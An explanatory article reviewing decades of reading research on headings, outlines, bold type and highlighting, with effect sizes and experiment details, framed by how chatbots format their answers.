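# Does structured formatting help readers understand? The evidence from information design research

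## What it means for formatting to help a reader

Structured formatting means the headings, vertical lists, bold type, tables and spacing that visibly divide or mark a text. Psychologists and designers have tested for decades whether it helps people read, mostly with textbooks, leaflets, legal documents and web pages. The question is now an everyday one because chatbots format so many of their answers this way. When a journalist writing for Columbia Journalism Review asked ChatGPT for the day's main US headlines in early 2025, it gave a 441-word reply with ten bullet points under five headings, and each story opened with a phrase in bold.

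Companies that build chatbots have not settled how much formatting is good for readers. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed its chatbot, Claude, to avoid over-formatting and to write reports and explanations in paragraphs without lists. The instruction appears in *System Prompts* (2026), which contains the standing instructions Claude receives at the start of each conversation. Anthropic had loosened the rule by September. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared a leaked copy of a newer prompt with its predecessor and found that Claude may now use lists when they help with complicated content. He thought the old rule had partly backfired, since the models "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. OpenAI, by contrast, was cutting bullets. The 28 May entry in its *Model Release Notes*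 (2026) describes an update to one of the models behind ChatGPT as easier to read, with fewer bullet-heavy answers. None of these documents reports a test on readers. User complaints do not settle much either. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Excessive used of "bold" formatting*, one user objected that almost half of an answer could be bold, which made it harder to read.

Chatbots format their answers heavily partly because of how developers compare and train them. A chatbot produces formatting by typing Markdown, which University of Victoria Libraries describe as a simple coding language that uses plain text to indicate formatting. A hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen makes a bullet, and double asterisks around a phrase make it bold. An arena is a website where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one.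 *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studies Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024, and points out that a ranking built from such votes measures preference and does not directly measure accuracy or ability. A reward model is a separate model that a developer trains on the preferences of people or other AI systems to score answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Arena voters and reward models both tend to favour formatted answers, but this does not show whether the voters understood those answers any better. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French platform, some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting instead.

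### Five outcomes

"Helping a reader" covers several different things, and an invented example makes it easier to keep them apart. Here is some household advice in prose:

> A radiator that is warm at the bottom and cold at the top has air trapped in it. Turn the heating off and wait half an hour, because a running pump draws in more air and the water is hot enough to scald. Hold a cloth under the valve at the top and open it a quarter turn with the radiator key. Air will hiss out. Close the valve when water follows. Losing the air lowers the pressure in the system, so check the gauge on the boiler and add water if it reads below 1 bar.

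And here is much the same advice as a chatbot might lay it out:

> **How to bleed a radiator**
>
> - **Sign of trapped air:** warm at the bottom, cold at the top
> - **Before you start:** turn the heating off and wait half an hour
> - **Open:** hold a cloth under the top valve and give it a quarter turn with the radiator key
> - **Close:** when water follows the air
> - **Afterwards:** check the boiler gauge and add water if it reads **below 1 bar**

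*Search time* is how long a reader takes to find a given fact, such as the pressure at which the boiler needs water. Readers would probably find that figure faster in the list, because it is in bold on the last line. *Recall* is what a reader can reproduce from memory. An experimenter might test it by taking the page away and asking for the steps the next day.

*Comprehension* is the understanding a reader shows by answering questions that require inference or application, with or without the text at hand. One such question is whether opening the valve will fix a radiator that is hot at the top and cold at the bottom. Neither version contains the answer, but a reader who understands that air collects at the top can work out that opening the valve won't help, because trapped air would have made the top cold.

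*Preference* is which version a reader chooses or rates more highly. *Perceived understanding* is how well readers believe they have understood a text, usually measured by a rating they give before any test. Both are readers' own judgements, so neither can substitute for measuring what readers can do with the text.

The format that works best for one of these outcomes may not work best for another. In *What Do Technical Communicators Need to Know about Information Design?*, Schriver (2013) reviewed studies of type size and concluded that people read 10-point type more slowly but more accurately than 12-point type, and that most prefer 12 points or larger. In experiments summarised in *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing* (Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley, 2012), people searched a text faster when its sections had plain consecutive numbers, but outlined it better when the numbers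 showed which sections belonged under which. Cauchard, Eyrolle and colleagues (2010) measured only search, so their results are good evidence about search but weak evidence about understanding. They gave people texts with no signals, paragraph marks, headings that named the topic, or fake headings that did not, and found that paragraph marks and topic headings were both very helpful for searching.

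### What a reader builds from a text

The psychologist Walter Kintsch's influential account of how people understand what they read helps to explain why a layout could improve some outcomes and not others. *Comprehension*, by Kintsch and Rawson, describes several levels of processing, in which readers form three kinds of representation: of the wording, of the ideas the text states, and of the situation it describes.

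Readers have to recognise the words and group them into phrases, but they usually retain the exact wording of only the most recent clause, according to Graesser and Zwaan's summary of Kintsch's models. They remember the *textbase* for longer. This consists of the ideas that the text states, without their original phrasing, and the links between them. Some links are local, like the one between the running pump and the half-hour wait, while others join whole sections into a pattern of topics. Readers also build a *situation model*, a mental model of what the text describes, by combining the text with what they already know.

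Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the difference with two sentences from a lesson on the heart. According to the lesson, blood can flow from the upper chambers down into the lower ones through openings that are called valves because they open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase could repeat this by rote and report that it was about valves. To draw correct inferences about how the heart works, the reader must also remember where the chambers are and fit the valves between them. A reader can do fairly well on a recall test with the textbase, but needs a situation model to answer the question about the radiator with the cold bottom.

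Formatting could act at any of these levels. Researchers use the word *signal* for a device that points to a text's structure or important parts without adding content, such as a heading or bold type. Bold, size and spacing affect how easily readers notice particular words. Readers soon forget the exact wording, so these cues presumably have a lasting effect only through what they led readers to notice. Schriver warns that too much boldface, or too many lists in a row, flattens the visual hierarchy until readers can no longer tell what is important.

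Headings can help readers form the textbase by naming the topics and showing where each begins. Without headings, readers have to guess the topics, and Kintsch and Rawson describe experiments in which they relied on superficial cues to do so. In one by Kieras, people who read short texts covering two related topics and then chose between two titles heavily favoured the topic that came first. In another, by Surber, readers were more likely to list a concept as a main topic if the text had repeated the same word for it, whether or not the concept was important. Well-chosen headings could correct such mistakes, though bolding the wrong phrase could presumably cause more of them.

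Lists could make the links between neighboring ideas easier or harder to follow. Bullets group parallel items so that a reader can compare them. But a writer who breaks a paragraph into bullets often cuts words such as "because" and "so", and the reader then has to work out how the ideas connect.

Layout can do less to help a reader build a situation model. Bold type cannot supply a mental picture of air rising inside a radiator. A heading can bring to mind something the reader already knows, and Lemarié and colleagues conclude from their review that this is how titles influence the interpretation of vague passages. But a reader new to the subject has less knowledge to recall. Kintsch and Rawson stress that learning from an unfamiliar text can take a great deal of conscious effort, as the reader retrieves any relevant knowledge and connects the new information to it. Readers still have to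 make that effort when the layout makes facts easy to find.

All this processing takes place in *working memory*, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Its capacity depends at least partly on short-term memory, which Kintsch and Rawson put at about four chunks. They conclude from this limit that reading a text creates no new association between two ideas unless both are in working memory at the same time. Capacity also differs between people. Daneman and Carpenter asked readers to read a series of sentences and then recall the last word of each. The number of words they can recall varies from about two to six, and it predicts their scores on ordinary comprehension tests. To Kintsch, such figures seem too low to account for everything a good reader must keep in mind.

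Given the limit, layout can plausibly help by keeping related facts close together and easy to glance back at. It may also do harm when bullets and subheadings separate a cause from its effect. A page in short blocks is not necessarily easier to hold in mind. Technical writers use "chunking" to mean breaking up a text with white space or lists, but Schriver notes that in psychology a chunk is a package of related information in long-term memory. In that sense, four bullets are four chunks only for a reader who already knows the contents of each bullet as a unit.

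### Effect size

Researchers use different tests with different maximum scores, so they often convert their results to a common scale. An *effect size*, written *d* or *g*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores, for which the usual measure is the standard deviation. (The letter *g* normally marks a version with a small correction for small groups.)

Suppose 50 people read the radiator advice in prose and score 12 out of 20 on average, while 50 others read the list and average 13. If the standard deviation is 4 in both groups, then

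*d* = (13 − 12) / 4 = 0.25.

If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average reader of the list does better than about 60 per cent of prose readers. If the format made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent. The same one-point gain on a test with a standard deviation of 2 would give *d* = 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, though a small effect may matter a good deal on a medicine label that millions of people use.

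The value of *d* also varies by chance. With 50 people in each group, its margin of error is about 0.4 in either direction, so the result of 0.25 in this example is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one. An experimenter would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25. A small study that finds "no significant difference" between two layouts has therefore not shown that they work equally well.

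### Three confounds

The two radiator passages would make a poor experiment, for reasons that recur throughout this research. Their wording differs, and the list leaves out the prose's explanations of why the reader should wait half an hour and why the pressure falls. The list is also shorter, at 67 words against 98, and a shorter text is quicker to read and search whatever its layout. Finally, the list's heading names the job, bleeding a radiator, which the prose never does. If readers of the list did better or worse on a test, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the bullets and the bold.

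Headings can add information to a text, which is easy to overlook because they look like pure layout. Lemarié and colleagues contrast the heading "Pandas", which only names a subject, with "Air Flow: Air Moves Faster across Top of Wing", which presumably states the section's main conclusion. Removing the second kind removes content along with the signal, and removing a summary from the top of a text removes even more. Some experimenters avoided this problem by putting the heading "Alternative Energy Sources" directly above a sentence stating that several alternative energy sources are available, so that the version without headings kept the same information. But if the experimenter also deletes the white space around the heading, the text loses another marker of where a new section begins. Lemarié and colleagues complain that researchers often don't describe how they constructed their headings,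 and that some never give an example, which makes older results hard to judge.

Length is the biggest problem in comparisons of chatbot answers. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. A voter who likes thorough answers will therefore often appear to like formatting. Adjusting for length does not fully solve the problem, because a longer answer may also be more complete, and the adjustment can then remove real quality along with the bias.

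A confounded comparison, in which two replies differ in wording, length and layout, can still help someone who has to choose between them and may only want to know which works better as a whole. It is much less useful to a writer deciding whether to add bullets to a finished paragraph. To test the layout of the radiator advice by itself, an experimenter would open both versions with the words "How to bleed a radiator", follow them with the same 98 words in the same order, and change only their appearance. One version would be a paragraph, and the other would put the same five sentences in five bullets, with the heading and the figure of 1 bar in bold.

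## Headings and overviews: the Lorch experiments

Much of what psychologists know about headings comes from experiments that Robert Lorch, Elizabeth Lorch and their colleagues have run since the 1980s, mostly with college students. Lorch (1989) reviewed the field in *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes* and found that nearly every kind of signal, from titles and headings to summaries and underlining, improved memory for the information it pointed to. Memory for the rest of the text often stayed the same. Researchers had paid much less attention to comprehension than to memory.

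The Lorches explain the pattern by supposing that readers of an informative text build a mental outline of its topics and attach the details to it. Lorch (1993), in *Integration of Topic and Subordinate Information During Reading*, tested the second part of this idea. Students read about subjects such as the great apes, one sentence at a time, and were occasionally interrupted to do sums for 30 seconds. They then took an average of 2.90 seconds to read the next sentence without a reminder, 2.69 seconds after a reminder of the last sentence they had read, and 2.64 seconds after a reminder of the paragraph's topic sentence. The topic sentence therefore helped them resume reading about as much as the previous sentence did, which suggests that readers connect a new detail to both.

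### Why training can replace headings

If readers need an outline, a heading could help by supplying one of its entries or by prompting them to make an outline at all. *Effects of Organizational Signals on Text-Processing Strategies* (Lorch and Lorch, 1995) sets out two hypotheses along these lines: signals either cause readers to change how they read or make it easier for them to take in topics they were already trying to follow.

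In *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies*, Sanchez, Lorch and Lorch (2001) had students read a text on 12 topics and then recall it. Half of the students read a version with a heading above every subsection, and half read the same text without headings. The researchers also trained half of the students to construct a mental outline as they read and to go through it when recalling the text. Students who had the training, the headings or both remembered the topics and their organisation better than students who had neither.

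The trained students who read the plain text had the same information as the untrained ones, but did better because they noticed when the topic changed and kept a list of topics to work through afterwards. Headings seem to prompt untrained readers to do the same. If the students had already been tracking the topics as well as they could, telling them to do so should have made little difference. So the result favours the idea that headings change how people read, and it implies that many students can follow a text's structure but don't bother to.

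Some readers pay attention to a text's topic structure without any help. Hyönä, Lorch and Kaakinen (2002), in *Individual differences in reading to summarize expository text*, recorded people's eye movements and sorted them into four groups. The fast linear readers, for example, never looked back at earlier text, while the slow linear readers reread each sentence before moving on. *How task instructions and topic signaling affect text processing*, by Zhang, Hyönä and colleagues, also found four groups. One group, the "topic structure processors", spent plenty of time on the sentences that introduced topics, whether or not the experimenters had underlined them. Such readers presumably have less to gain from headings.

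In *Effects of topic headings on text processing*, Hyönä and Lorch (2004) tracked adults' eye movements as they read one text with topic headings and one without. With headings, the readers processed the sentence introducing each topic more easily and later mentioned more topics in their summaries.

Cauchard and colleagues studied how readers locate headings on a page by having 88 students each search two 2,700-word texts for the answer to a question. In one of the texts, the computer hid everything except the line the student was looking at and about two lines above and below it. Hiding the rest of the page nearly doubled the search time when the text had topic headings, from 31 seconds to 59, but made no reliable difference when the text had no signals (184 seconds with the whole page in view and 165 with most of it hidden). The students must have been spotting headings in their peripheral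 vision and jumping to them. Someone who reads a text from start to finish has less reason to do this.

### What readers remember

The Lorches published two sets of experiments in 1996 that show the limits of the benefit. *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization* (Lorch and Lorch, 1996) found that headings helped students recall unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. The Lorches' explanation is that headings and familiarity both make a topic easier to retrieve from memory. A reader who already knows that oil spills are an environmental problem can probably recall them without a heading, but is more likely to forget an unfamiliar topic unless something made it stand out.

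When students wrote summaries instead, headings had the same effect on familiar and unfamiliar topics. A heading made students more likely to include a topic that the text discussed only briefly, but made less difference to one discussed at length. Readers apparently take both length and headings as evidence of importance, so a heading can make a minor point seem like a major one.

The other set, *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text* (Lorch and Lorch, 1996), involved 139 students. Signals often did not affect how much of the text the students recalled, but consistently affected which parts. This fits the idea of a mental outline, since someone with a good outline will cover more topics but not necessarily more facts. An experimenter who counts only the total number of ideas recalled may therefore conclude that headings have no effect.

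### The information in a heading

Most of these experiments compared a text that had headings with one that didn't, which makes it hard to know what about the headings mattered. A heading does several jobs at once. Lemarié and colleagues separate them in a theory called SARA, short for "Signaling Available, Relevant, Accessible" information. According to SARA, any signal stands in for a sentence about the text itself. The heading "Oil Spills", for instance, is a compressed way of writing "I title this part of the text 'Oil Spills'". Such a signal can do one or more of seven things:

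- mark a boundary, as a row of asterisks does
- give a section a label that people can use to refer to it
- identify the section's topic ("Oil Spills")
- identify its function ("Summary")
- show its place in a sequence ("Chapter 2")
- show its place in a hierarchy, as when section 2.1 comes under section 2
- emphasise something

The theory predicts that a signal will affect readers only if its information is relevant to their goals, and that the size of the effect depends on how easily they can get at that information. An outline at the start of a text and the headings within it can contain the same words, but the outline shows the whole organisation at once, while readers of the headings have to piece it together as they go. The advantage of headings is that each one brings relevant knowledge to mind just as the reader needs it.

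Lemarié and colleagues describe experiments designed to isolate these functions. In one, people had limited time to read a long text and prepare to recall its main points. All the sections had numbered headings, but for some readers the experimenters replaced two of the numbers with the word "summary". Those readers recalled more from the two sections because they had worked out that the summaries were a good use of their time. The word didn't describe the subject of either section, so it helped readers only to decide where to look.

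### The same information in a sentence

A heading usually combines words with a distinctive appearance. If readers did equally well with the same words in an ordinary sentence, the layout would be adding nothing. *Signaling topic structure via headings or preview sentences* (Lorch, Lemarié and Chen, 2013) reports two experiments that tested this with texts about energy problems and their possible solutions.

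The first experiment involved 134 students. Each text had three major topics and 13 subtopics. In one version, every topic and subtopic had a bold heading, and the subtopic headings were also underlined and sat on the same line as the text they introduced. In the other version, a plain sentence at the start of each section gave the same information, such as "One of the environmental problems is air pollution" instead of the heading "Air Pollution". Both versions had white space before each major section. The students read for understanding at their own pace, without knowing that the experimenters were interested in the text's topics. They then put the text away and took two tests. In the first, they were given each major topic and had to name its subtopics. In the second, they answered 13 questions about details, such as what proportion of Americans live where air pollution regularly exceeds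 federal standards.

Students who had the headings recalled 4.33 subtopics on average, and those who had the preview sentences recalled 3.15. This is a medium effect size of about 0.55. Neither group did well, since even 4.33 is only a third of the subtopics. The two groups answered almost the same number of questions about details correctly, 5.51 with headings and 5.21 with preview sentences. Lorch and colleagues had wondered whether headings might draw attention away from the content, but found no sign of it.

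In the second experiment, 120 students read a text to outline it, so they had good reason to look for topics. The researchers added a version with no signals and a fourteenth subtopic. Half the students kept the text while they wrote the outline, and the other half worked from memory. The table shows the average number of topics they included, out of 17.

| | No signals | Preview sentences | Headings |
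|---|---|---|---|
| Text available | 11.75 | 15.50 | 16.20 |
| From memory | 9.15 | 10.40 | 12.35 |
| Both groups together | 10.45 | 12.95 | 14.28 |

Headings and preview sentences both helped, with effect sizes of 1.16 and 0.76 compared with no signals. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Lorch and colleagues conclude that layout matters when readers aren't looking for topics, because bold type catches their attention, but matters much less when the task has already made them alert to topics.

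This account is sensible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The advantage of headings over preview sentences was similar in the two experiments, at about 0.55 in the first and 0.40 in the second. With some 40 students for each kind of signal, the second estimate has a margin of error of more than 0.4 either way. Headings may well have had much the same advantage in both experiments, but the second was too small to confirm it. The largest gap in the table between headings and preview sentences is among the students who outlined from memory, though this could also be due to chance. An experimenter would have to vary the task within a single large study to show that it makes the difference, as Lorch and colleagues recommend.

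They also acknowledge a confound. Their headings differed from the preview sentences in wording as well as typography. "Air Pollution" is shorter than a full sentence and names only the topic, which might make it easier to remember even in plain type. The obvious test is to add a version with the preview sentences in bold and another with the headings in plain type. Until someone runs it, the fairest reading is that short, bold headings help people remember which topics the text covered, and that some unknown part of this benefit comes from the bold.

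### Do headings help people understand?

Listing subtopics and writing outlines test whether people know what a text covers. There is less evidence on whether headings help them understand it, and the results are more mixed. Lemarié and colleagues report that headings typically make no difference when people are tested on recognising specific content, citing experiments by Spyridakis and Standal among others. Spyridakis later wrote eight versions of each of two passages, varying headings, preview sentences and connecting words such as "therefore". These signals improved comprehension, especially of the main ideas and especially two weeks after reading, but headings were only one of the three.

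A more recent experiment found a large effect from headings alone. Prinz-Weiß and König, in *Caption it! The impact of headings on learning from texts* (2023), had 51 university students in Germany read five texts of about 500 words on unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as diatoms and moors. For about half of the students, each paragraph had a bold heading in the form of a question. After reading all five texts, the students answered six questions about each one, three on details and three that required inference. On the inference questions, the students with headings averaged 1.54 correct answers out of 3, against 0.82 for those without, an effect size of 1.00. On the detail questions, they averaged 1.82 against 1.50, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups read at the same speed.

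An effect of 1.00 is very large for a change as small as adding headings, and with about 25 students in each group, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Much of the effect may also be due to the headings being phrased as questions. Prinz-Weiß and König chose this form because earlier research suggested that questions within a text encourage deeper processing. They suspect that the headings directed students towards the relationships and processes that the inference questions tested. If so, a plain label such as "Diatoms on the seabed" might do much less. The estimated effect on memory was 0.52, which the experiment was too small to distinguish from zero, so the results don't show that headings help understanding but not memory.

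Prinz-Weiß and König also asked the students, after each text, to predict how many questions they would get right. Without headings, students overestimated their scores on the inference questions by 0.42 of a question per text. With headings, their predictions were close to their scores. This greater accuracy came mainly from higher scores rather than better self-knowledge, since the two groups made similar predictions (1.24 correct answers without headings and 1.44 with them). On the detail questions, students without headings predicted their scores almost perfectly, while those with headings underestimated theirs by a third of a question.

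### Outlines and summaries

An overview presents a text's topics together before the main text. Ponce, Mayer and Méndez (2023) combined the results of experiments on outlines in a meta-analysis. They analyzed outlines that came with the text separately from those that students had to write while reading.

| | Memory tests | Comprehension tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outline provided with the text | *g* = 0.61 | *g* = 0.34 |
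| Outline written by the student | *g* = 0.59 | *g* = 0.59 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a ready-made outline would outscore about 73 per cent of students without one on a memory test, but only 63 per cent on a comprehension test. Students who wrote their own outlines gained equally on both. The figures come from different sets of experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the pattern makes sense if working out how the topics fit together is part of understanding a text. Lemarié and colleagues raise a similar possibility about headings that state a general point. Such a heading helps readers who would have missed the point, but those who could have worked it out might have understood the text better by doing so.

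Some of the largest effects come from QuikScan, a format that combines summaries and headings with cues that help readers find their way from a summary to the relevant passage. *QuikScan formatting as a means to improve text recall* (van der Meij, van der Meij and Farkas, 2013) compared it with ordinary text in two experiments, with 41 and 58 university students. The effect sizes on higher-order questions were 1.24 and 1.27. These results don't isolate the effect of the headings or the layout, because QuikScan readers also see the main points twice, in the summary and again in the text. That repetition would probably help them even if the page had no formatting. An experiment could test this by giving the comparison group the same summaries in plain paragraphs.

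### Headings that mislead

A vague heading usually misses a chance to help readers but does little harm. When Cauchard and colleagues replaced every letter of their headings with an X, students took 84 seconds to find an answer, compared with 45 seconds with the real headings. They were no slower with the X's than with paragraph marks alone.

Headings can do more harm when they are informative but wrong, or cover only part of the text. Lemarié and colleagues review experiments in which people read a text with two competing themes under a title that favoured one. The readers organised their memory around the title and remembered less about the other theme. In research on technical documents, users failed to identify the topics that the titles left out. When a title indicated that a vague passage was about something familiar, readers sometimes "remembered" content that wasn't there.

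Leaving some sections without headings causes a similar problem. In *Effects of headings on text summarization*, Lorch, Lorch and colleagues (2001) gave students texts with headings on all, half or none of the subtopics. Students were more likely to include a topic in their summaries if it had a heading, and this advantage was greatest when only half the topics had headings. But in that version, they included the topics without headings less often than when the text had no headings. Students evidently took the lack of a heading as a sign that a topic didn't matter.

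Even a mark without words can mislead readers. In an experiment that Lemarié and colleagues describe, a row of asterisks before a paragraph made readers much more likely to pick out statements from that paragraph as important, even when the paragraph dealt with a subordinate point.

A text may also have too many headings. Effortmark's *Good headings help, bad headings hurt* describes a 2006 experiment by Bartell, Schultz and Spyridakis, in which engineering students read articles about arthritis and answered questions from memory. On screen, students did best with a heading about every 200 words, but no better with one every 100 words than with none. On paper, the number of headings made little difference. Effortmark ranks the on-screen versions but doesn't report how much the results differed, so the ranking could be due to chance. Lorch and colleagues also suspect that headings lose their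 effect as they become more frequent. They suggest using headings for the main divisions of a text and introducing minor ones with an ordinary sentence, though they call this idea highly speculative.

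## Bold and highlighted text: eighty years of experiments

Bold type and highlighting are easier to test than headings because they add no words. Any difference in scores between readers of a marked copy and readers of a plain one must come from the marks or from chance. Psychologists have run experiments on marked text since at least 1938, more often with underlining or highlighting than with bold.

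Ponce, Mayer and Méndez, who combined the experiments on outlines, had already published a meta-analysis of highlighting in 2022. It covered experiments in which school or college students read an academic text with or without highlighting and then took a test of memory or comprehension. They found 36 published articles that met their standards, the latest from 2019, and took 85 effect sizes from them. In some experiments the students highlighted the text themselves, and in others an instructor or experimenter had highlighted it beforehand.

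| | Memory | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting by the student | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Highlighting supplied with the text | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The second row applies to writers deciding whether to bold text for their readers. In a class of 100, an effect of 0.44 would lift the average student from 50th place to about 33rd. If that student did the highlighting instead, they would rise to about 36th on a memory test and about 42nd on a comprehension test, though Ponce and colleagues did not count the comprehension gain as an improvement.

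Highlighting text themselves helped college students (0.39) more than school students (0.24), while supplied highlighting helped both (0.41 and 0.48). Ponce and colleagues suggest that college students have a better sense of what to mark. They also think that highlighting generally encourages fairly superficial processing, which is enough for remembering a text but not for understanding it. That explanation fits the first row of the table better than the second, where comprehension improved as much as memory.

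The averages are probably somewhat too high. Researchers and journals are less likely to publish an experiment that found no effect, and statistical checks can only estimate how many such results are missing. Also, with supplied highlighting, the experimenter who marks the text often writes the test too, and may mark the sentences that contain the answers. Outside an experiment, a writer who puts a phrase in bold usually doesn't know what the reader will need it for.

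### Why a marked phrase is remembered

People who study a list in which one item differs from the rest, such as a number among words, tend to remember the odd item best. Psychologists call this the *isolation effect*, or the von Restorff effect after Hedwig von Restorff, who described it in 1933. A bold phrase in a plain paragraph stands out in the same way. It catches the eye, and the reader may also think the writer considers it important. Either way, the reader attends to it for longer and is more likely to remember it.

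Eye-tracking experiments support the middle step. Schneider and colleagues combined them in a 2018 meta-analysis of signals in learning materials, which TUM Clearinghouse's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* summarises in German for teachers. Learners looked longer at marked passages than at the same passages without marks (effect size 0.39).

If readers have a fixed amount of time, the extra time they spend on bold phrases leaves less for the rest. However, Lorch's 1989 review found that memory for unmarked text often stayed the same. One reason may be that readers take longer, as learners did with signaled materials in Schneider and colleagues' analysis (0.30). Some of the benefit of marking a text may therefore come from studying it for longer.

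That can't explain every result, because some experimenters held the time roughly constant. *Typographical and Spatial Cues that Facilitate Learning from Textbooks* describes an experiment in which 96 undergraduates studied 2,866 words from a biology textbook for about ten minutes. Half read the standard layout and half read a version with typographic and spatial cues. The experimenters used capital letters for emphasis because they were easier to type than bold on a typewriter. The students with the cues did better on recall and multiple-choice tests, but their text differed in spacing as well as emphasis, so the capitals may not explain the difference.

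The advantage may also fade. *Typographic Cueing on Screen* (Dyson and Gregory) notes that in studies of print, the benefit to recall is clearest when readers are tested immediately after reading. A mark that helps memory also does not necessarily help people find things. *On Effects of Indentation and Underlining in Reference Work* (Wendt and Weckerle) reports a test of 252 children aged 10 to 12, in which indenting keywords made them faster to recognise but underlining did not.

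### Signals of every kind

Schneider and colleagues' meta-analysis is much broader than the one on highlighting. It covers 103 studies with 12,201 participants, and its signals include arrows, labels on diagrams and emphasis in a speaker's voice. The average effect was 0.53 for remembering the material and 0.33 for *transfer* (applying it to new problems). In a class of 100, these effects correspond to ranks of about 30th and 37th. Signals also slightly reduced the mental effort of learning (0.25). The meta-analysis included theses and conference papers as well as journal articles, so missing null results should be less of a problem here.

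The category closest to chatbot formatting is what TUM Clearinghouse calls structuring aids in text, such as headings and bold words. These aids had an effect of 0.71 on memory, from 57 comparisons, and 0.35 on transfer, from only nine. Because the figures combine headings with bold words, they don't measure the effect of bold type alone. Colour in text had an effect of 0.70 on memory, but this came from only two comparisons and was not statistically significant.

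Alpizar, Adesope and Wong (2020), in *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments*, found a smaller average effect of 0.38 across 29 experimental studies with 2,726 participants. The benefit appeared in the high-quality studies and in those that controlled for what people already knew, so careless experiments are unlikely to have produced the whole effect. Schneider and colleagues found no sign that beginners gained more than knowledgeable learners, but a meta-analysis by Richter and colleagues found signs that they did.

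The three meta-analyses broadly agree that signals help, by roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. They may include some of the same experiments, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Their averages also combine arrows, headings and highlighter pen, which makes them weak evidence about whether a particular bold phrase will help.

### An experiment on screen

In all but one of the studies that Ponce and colleagues combined, people read on paper. *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading* (Mason, Ronconi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether highlighting also helps on a screen, where earlier research suggests that people read more superficially. Italian university students read a 1,028-word text about stem cells. One group highlighted the text with the mouse, another received it with the important parts already highlighted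 in yellow, and a control group read it plain.

The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions, 17 on facts stated in the text and eight that required inference. They also answered four open questions by applying what they had learned, for example by suggesting uses for blood stem cells. They took the tests again two weeks later. The first round had 192 students, and the main analysis used the 170 who completed both rounds.

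| | Already highlighted | Highlighted by the student | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time (minutes) | 8.1 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Facts (out of 17) | 12.52 | 12.61 | 12.50 |
| Facts, two weeks later | 11.03 | 10.16 | 10.42 |
| Inference (out of 8) | 6.12 | 6.18 | 5.82 |
| Inference, two weeks later | 5.61 | 5.51 | 5.37 |
| Application (out of 12) | 6.20 | 5.95 | 6.36 |
| Application, two weeks later | 5.34 | 5.88 | 6.37 |

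Highlighting had no overall effect on any of these outcomes, even though students who did their own highlighting spent over three minutes longer on the text than the control group. Highlighting also did not affect how accurately students judged their own performance.

The result for supplied highlighting is surprising because all but one of the questions on facts and inference depended on information that was already highlighted in yellow. On the first test of facts, the students with the highlighted text beat the control group by only 0.02 of a question, an effect size of about 0.01. With groups of this size, the margin of error is nearly 0.4 either way, so the result narrowly rules out the 0.44 in the meta-analysis. On the inference questions, the effect was about 0.23 with a similar margin, which is compatible with the meta-analysis on comprehension.

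Two features of the experiment may have hidden a benefit. First, Mason and colleagues removed 23 students from the control group because they had highlighted or taken notes without being asked. The 50 who remained had only read the text, and they may have differed from the students in the other groups, whom the researchers had not selected in this way. Second, an expert had chosen 34 pieces of information at three levels of importance, or one for about every 30 words, and the students saw all of them highlighted, so little of the highlighting could stand out.

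Mason and colleagues did find that the effect of highlighting depended on *cognitive reflection*, the ability to override an intuitive answer and think again. They measured it with six puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among students with the yellow text, each extra puzzle solved was associated with about 0.58 more correct answers to questions about facts. Among those who did their own highlighting, it was associated with 0.18 fewer, though the true figure could easily be zero.

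Mason and colleagues conclude that reflective readers make better use of highlighting that someone else supplies, but the evidence is thin. The two highlighting groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the control group, in which each extra puzzle solved was associated with about 0.34 more correct answers. Reflective students tend to do better on tests anyway, and the experiment doesn't show that highlighting improved their scores further.

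The last row of the table shows that over two weeks, the students with the yellow text got worse at applying what they had read, while the other two groups hardly changed. Chance would rarely produce such a pattern (*p* = 0.002). Mason and colleagues speculate that ready-made highlighting may let people read superficially, so that what they learn doesn't last. But they had predicted no differences in application, and 22 students had dropped out by the second test, so another experiment should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

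### How much to mark

The isolation effect implies that each additional mark makes the others less useful. A reader in a hurry can concentrate on the bold text if one sentence in 20 is bold, but if ten are, half the text is still left to read and the plain sentences stand out as much as the bold ones.

Lorch, Lorch and Klusewitz tested this in 1995 by varying how much of a text they marked. Readers remembered the marked information better when there were few marks, but not when there were many. The forum user who complained that almost half of a chatbot's answer could be bold was describing heavily marked text.

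The same limit applies when readers mark their own texts. In 1974 Fowler and Barker gave people articles about boredom and city life. *Durability of Students’ Learning Strategies Use and Beliefs Following a Classroom Intervention* describes four groups: one highlighted the articles, one read copies highlighted by peers, one read copies highlighted by the experimenters, and one read plain copies. According to Mason and colleagues, highlighting did not improve scores on the final test, and the more text people highlighted, the worse they did. Weaker readers might highlight more, so this correlation doesn't show that the extra highlighting lowered scores. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* reports a similar pattern in classrooms, where highlighting on screen was associated with better comprehension only up to a point.

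Better evidence comes from an experiment at the University of Waterloo, where Joshi and a colleague used a document reader that let people highlight no more than 150 words. They concluded that such a limit can improve comprehension. In the university's *Less highlighting may mean more learning*, Joshi says that 150 words may be too few for long, complex documents and suggests giving each section of a research paper its own limit.

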